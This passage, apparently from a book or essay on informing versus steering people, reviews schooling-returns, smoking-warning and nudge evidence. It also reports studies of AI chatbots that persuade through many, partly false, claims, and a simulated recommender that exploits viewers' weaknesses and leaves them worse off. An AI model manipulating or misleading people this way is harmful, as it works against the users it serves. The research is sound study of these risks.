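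Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) traces how that aim can turn into something worse. A man who gives in to temptation may say that his real self is the part that wanted to resist. Someone else can then claim to know better than he does what this real self wants. If that person also equates the real self with a larger group, such as a nation or a class, a ruler can force the man to serve the group and say that the man is only doing what he truly wants. Berlin accepted that a government may sometimes force people to do something for their own good, but he objected to the claim that this isn't really force because they have secretly agreed to it. Conly avoids this objection, since she admits that a ban on cigarettes would override some smokers' wishes. Those smokers can dispute her reasons, but they couldn't dispute a claim about their secret wishes if the government took their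 disagreement as evidence that they don't know what they really want.

### Telling pupils what school pays

In 2001 many boys in the Dominican Republic were leaving school at about fourteen, apparently because they didn't know how much more they could earn if they stayed. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, surveyed 2,250 boys in the last year of compulsory schooling. Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned 1,299 pesos, or 41%, more a month than men with only primary schooling. The boys expected a difference of only 329 pesos for themselves, and 42% expected none. Over 70% said they had learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their community. If neighbours tend to have similar incomes, a boy can easily miss how much school pays elsewhere.

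At half the schools, chosen at random, interviewers ended the survey by reading out the average earnings for each level of education. Four to six months later, the difference in earnings these boys expected had grown by 366 pesos more than at the other schools. This closed over a third of the gap between their beliefs and the measured figure. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school than boys at the other schools. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, providing such information added 0.23 years of education for every $100 spent.

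The information added 0.33 years of school among boys from the richer half of families, but only 0.04 among the poorer half, which could easily be chance. The poorer boys' expectations had risen by nearly as much, but Jensen thinks their families could not pay for more schooling or borrow the money. He had not designed the experiment to compare rich and poor, so the comparison is less secure than the main result. The proportion of boys who finished secondary school rose only from 30% to 32%, and that difference could also be chance.

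Jensen's adviser had good but imperfect knowledge. Men who finish school may earn more partly because they were more able or came from richer families. Jensen found similar returns when he tried to allow for this. The interviewers also told the boys that the figures were averages, not predictions about any one of them. A boy who had good reason to expect less could still use what he knew about himself, as Mill would have wanted.

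### Sixty years of warnings about smoking

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% by the early 2020s.

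Nobody ran an experiment that could show how much of this fall was due to information. Over the same decades, governments raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The 1970s help separate these causes a little. Cigarettes became cheaper relative to other goods during that decade, and most indoor bans came later, but the proportion of adults who smoked still fell from about 37% to 33%. Higher prices can't explain that drop, though the end of cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971 might explain part of it.

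In the mid-1960s, Americans with a university degree smoked almost as much as those without one, but they then quit much faster. If price had been the main cause, we would expect graduates to have quit more slowly, because a tax of a dollar a packet matters less to people with more money. Information is a better explanation, though graduates also had more friends who were quitting. Taxes mattered more later, once they were much higher. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette sales by about 4%.

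The warnings probably started the decline, and taxes and bans probably helped sustain it. But conditions favoured the warnings, because they were about a serious threat to something people already cared about, and the evidence for that threat kept growing.

### Good intentions and defiance

People who accept advice often fail to follow it. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, for instance to exercise more, and checked whether their behaviour changed too. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, enough to move the average person past about 75% of those who received no treatment. Behaviour shifted by 0.36, enough to move the average person past about 64%. Behaviour changed less when people had little control over it or when it was the kind of thing people do out of habit.

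Webb and Sheeran chose experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions, so their results apply only after people have decided to follow the advice. A campaign that persuades few people will change behaviour much less than these experiments did. We would also expect a gap between intentions and behaviour if people have a present bias.

Changing a belief may not change what a person wants either. In an experiment Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues published in 2014, telling American parents that the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism made them less likely to believe that it does. But the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate a future child, perhaps because they thought of other objections to replace the one they had lost. Later studies have often failed to find this backfire effect, so it is probably uncommon.

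Some messages provoke resistance because they sound like orders. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who feel their freedom is threatened want to restore it, sometimes by doing what they have been told not to do. He called this reactance, and Dostoevsky's underground man is an extreme example of it. In 1976 James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the idea with signs in university toilets. A sign that forbade writing on the walls under any circumstances attracted more graffiti than a polite request, especially when the stricter sign bore the name of a senior security official.

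A campaign can also fail without making anyone defiant. Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress provided nearly a billion dollars for advertisements telling young people not to take drugs. Robert Hornik and his colleagues, who evaluated the campaign, found no sign that it reduced marijuana use, and some signs that young people who saw more of the advertisements became more interested in trying the drug. The advertisements may have made them think that many people their age used it. If so, they believed what the advertisements implied about their peers while ignoring the advice. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because young people who saw more advertisements might have differed in other ways.

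### Steering without telling

A nudge seems to avoid these problems because it can work without changing anyone's beliefs. Joe doesn't need to believe anything about fruit to take it from the front of the counter. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, larger than the change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found.

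But researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which makes the average look too large. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated what the average would be without this selection.

| Nudges | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
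| Changing how options are arranged | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Helping people follow through | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The corrected figure for changing how options are arranged is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues also found that the effects of different nudges varied a lot, so an average near zero doesn't mean that none of them works.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the correction depends too heavily on one assumption. The statistical model assumes that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve's centre is near zero, there must be almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, and since 91% of the published effects are positive, most of the harmful results must have gone unpublished. But the published results would also fit a distribution in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot and hardly any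 backfire.

Replication Index also calculates that in Maier and colleagues' own model, nudges that push people in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. This figure would be almost as high if the average effect of all nudges were zero, because the true effects in the model have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the positive half of a bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, has an average of 0.24. The figure would help an official who could tell beforehand which nudges will work, but behavioural scientists have not been good at predicting that.

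A single number for nudging can also hide what people did. The largest effect in the collection, more than three standard deviations, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions on some days and customers ate more. Many of them finished the dish, so the amounts they ate hardly varied, which inflated the effect when it was expressed in standard deviations. The effect on calories for the whole meal was about 0.8 standard deviations.

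For governments, the records of their own trials are probably a better guide than academic journals to how well nudges work. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full trial records of two teams that run nudges for American governments. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to selective publication and to academic studies that were too small.

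The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of trials tested different things. The government teams mostly changed letters and emails, for example by simplifying them or adding a reminder, and rarely changed what happens to people who do nothing. Data Colada objects to calculating a single effect of nudging from such different interventions. Still, a gain of 1.4 points can be worthwhile. If a city sends a clearer letter to a million people at almost no cost, about 14,000 more of them will do what it asks.

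Nudges also seem to depend on what people already want. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports research in which a nudge's effect depended on whether people already wanted the option it favoured, but not on whether they were told about the nudge. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* found that information about what other people choose can steer someone who has no clear preference. This fits the cafeteria example, where Joe takes whatever comes first because he hasn't settled between fruit and cake. Someone who had been looking forward to cake all morning would take it even if the fruit came first.

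Even a successful nudge may work only once. A worker whose employer automatically enrolled him in a pension scheme stays in it without doing anything more, but a woman who buys a salad because it was at the front has to choose again tomorrow.

### Advisers that never run out of facts

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI chatbots every week, and some of these systems are better at changing minds than professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots and human persuaders tried to convince people of positions on British policy in written conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems moved it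 by 4.6 points more than the humans did.

The chatbots won largely by saying more. They wrote about 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

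The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely detect falsehoods, since the proportion of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had made things up. So an AI adviser can get people to believe it whether or not it is right. A government using one for a health campaign would probably persuade more people, and so would a company using one to sell supplements.

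Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot could change what people did. After each conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the chatbot gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something neutral. Professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by 7 pence.

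These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations when people got a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the first conversation. One conversation apparently does little to change what people want in the long run. Many conversations might do more, and people who use a chatbot for advice usually go back to it.

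A machine that learns about people can also influence them without convincing them of anything. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a website that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Let T measure how far a video is from her tastes, and S how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on her. In their model,

chance that she finishes the video = e^(−T − S)

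value of watching it to her = 10 − 100T

where doing something else instead has a value of 0. Suppose one video suits her taste and has few tricks that work on her, with T at 0.05 and S at 0.60. She finishes it 52% of the time and gets a value of 5. Another suits her less but has the right tricks, with T at 0.15 and S at 0.05. She finishes it 82% of the time, although watching it leaves her worse off by 5. A system that wants her to finish will recommend the second.

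In the simulation, a system given both the users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of the videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of about −2.4. When a system recommended what they would most enjoy, users finished only 46% of the videos but gained about 3.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that information about people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than information about their values. A system with information only about people's values has to offer them something they value, while one with information only about their weaknesses can exploit them immediately. This is a problem for methods that try to infer values from behaviour by modelling people's mistakes, because the same model shows where people are easy to exploit. Gorman and Armstrong therefore want systems to learn values directly.

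Their simulation supports a narrower conclusion. A system that starts with the users' tastes treats them better at first, but it learns their weaknesses from what they watch and eventually treats them as badly as the others do. Only the system that aims at the users' enjoyment leaves them better off, so the lasting difference comes from the goal. The order could still matter if engineers use the early period, before a system has learned how to exploit people, to notice that its goal is wrong and correct it.

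### Informing people and changing what they want

The formula for expected utility gives one way to distinguish informing someone, which changes the probabilities, from changing what he ultimately wants, which changes the values. The Dominican boys wanted to earn money both before and after the survey. They became keener on school because they now thought it was more likely to lead to a good income.

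So information can change what someone wants as a means to something else. One way to test whether it has done more than that would be to tell one of the boys a year later that the figures were wrong and that school makes no difference to earnings. He should lose the extra interest if he wanted school only for the money, but if he has discovered that he loves mathematics, he will want to stay anyway.

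Despite this distinction, informing people can still harm them. An adviser can mislead someone with true statements by leaving out others. If the interviewers had told the boys what graduates earn but hidden large school fees, the advice would have been bad even though every figure was correct. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in a conversation has many opportunities to mislead in this way. Listeners may also be unable to tell information from misinformation, like the participants who didn't notice false claims.

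Warnings about smoking illustrate how hard the line is to draw. Jensen cites a 1990 study by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found that people overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking and smoked less as a result. If Viscusi was right, a health department that cared only about accurate beliefs would have told people that the risk was lower than they feared, and more of them would have smoked. Critics replied that young smokers underestimate how hard it will be to stop, which the department could also have told them. Officials who choose which of these facts to share based on the effect on smoking are trying to influence behaviour as well as inform people.

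Some people want help changing what they value. A student who takes a music class hoping to learn to love symphonies wants more than information from her teacher. A smoker who wants to quit might similarly welcome pictures that make cigarettes disgusting. Both have already chosen the goal, so the teacher and the health department can justify their influence by that goal. If a smoker doesn't want to quit, the health department needs a different justification for making cigarettes disgusting to him, and facts about lung cancer don't provide one.

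### Missing facts and missing motives

The most promising plans tell people something they don't know about how to get what they already want. Jensen's statement did this, and so does a warning about a broken bridge. Such advice is easier to get right, because the adviser only has to know the facts and make a reasonable guess about a common aim, such as earning money or staying alive. People can also check it, at least in principle, since others will find out if the boys who stay at school don't earn more.

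A plan to give people a new aim has to do more than inform them. The young people in the anti-drugs campaign already knew that the government disapproved of drugs, and the advertisements had to make them share that view. Chernyshevsky's plan has the same difficulty, because a seamstress who would rather take the afternoon off than work for the common good doesn't lack information about her work. An adviser can be wrong about what people ought to want, and there is no agreed way to discover the mistake. People may also resist if they notice that someone is trying to change their aims.

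No experiment has compared the two kinds of plan, and the comparison between school and drugs isn't fair, since the campaign against drugs also aimed at a different kind of behaviour. Over many decades, the campaign against smoking probably changed what people wanted, partly by making smoking less respectable. But it began with a fact that mattered to nearly everyone, and taxes and bans later helped it.

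Things other than a missing fact can also stop people from getting what they want. The poorest boys believed that school would raise their earnings but still left, so they probably needed money. The gym member wants to be fit and knows that exercise is good for her, so a contract that is easy to cancel would help her more than another leaflet. The students caught in the TikTok trap need a way to leave together. In each case, someone who knows what the obstacle is can help without deciding what these people's lives should be about.

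The notice in the cafeteria might help a customer who is trying to eat less sugar and doesn't know that the bran muffin contains as much as the cake. But it doesn't help a customer who already knows what is in the cake and has decided he would rather enjoy his lunch.
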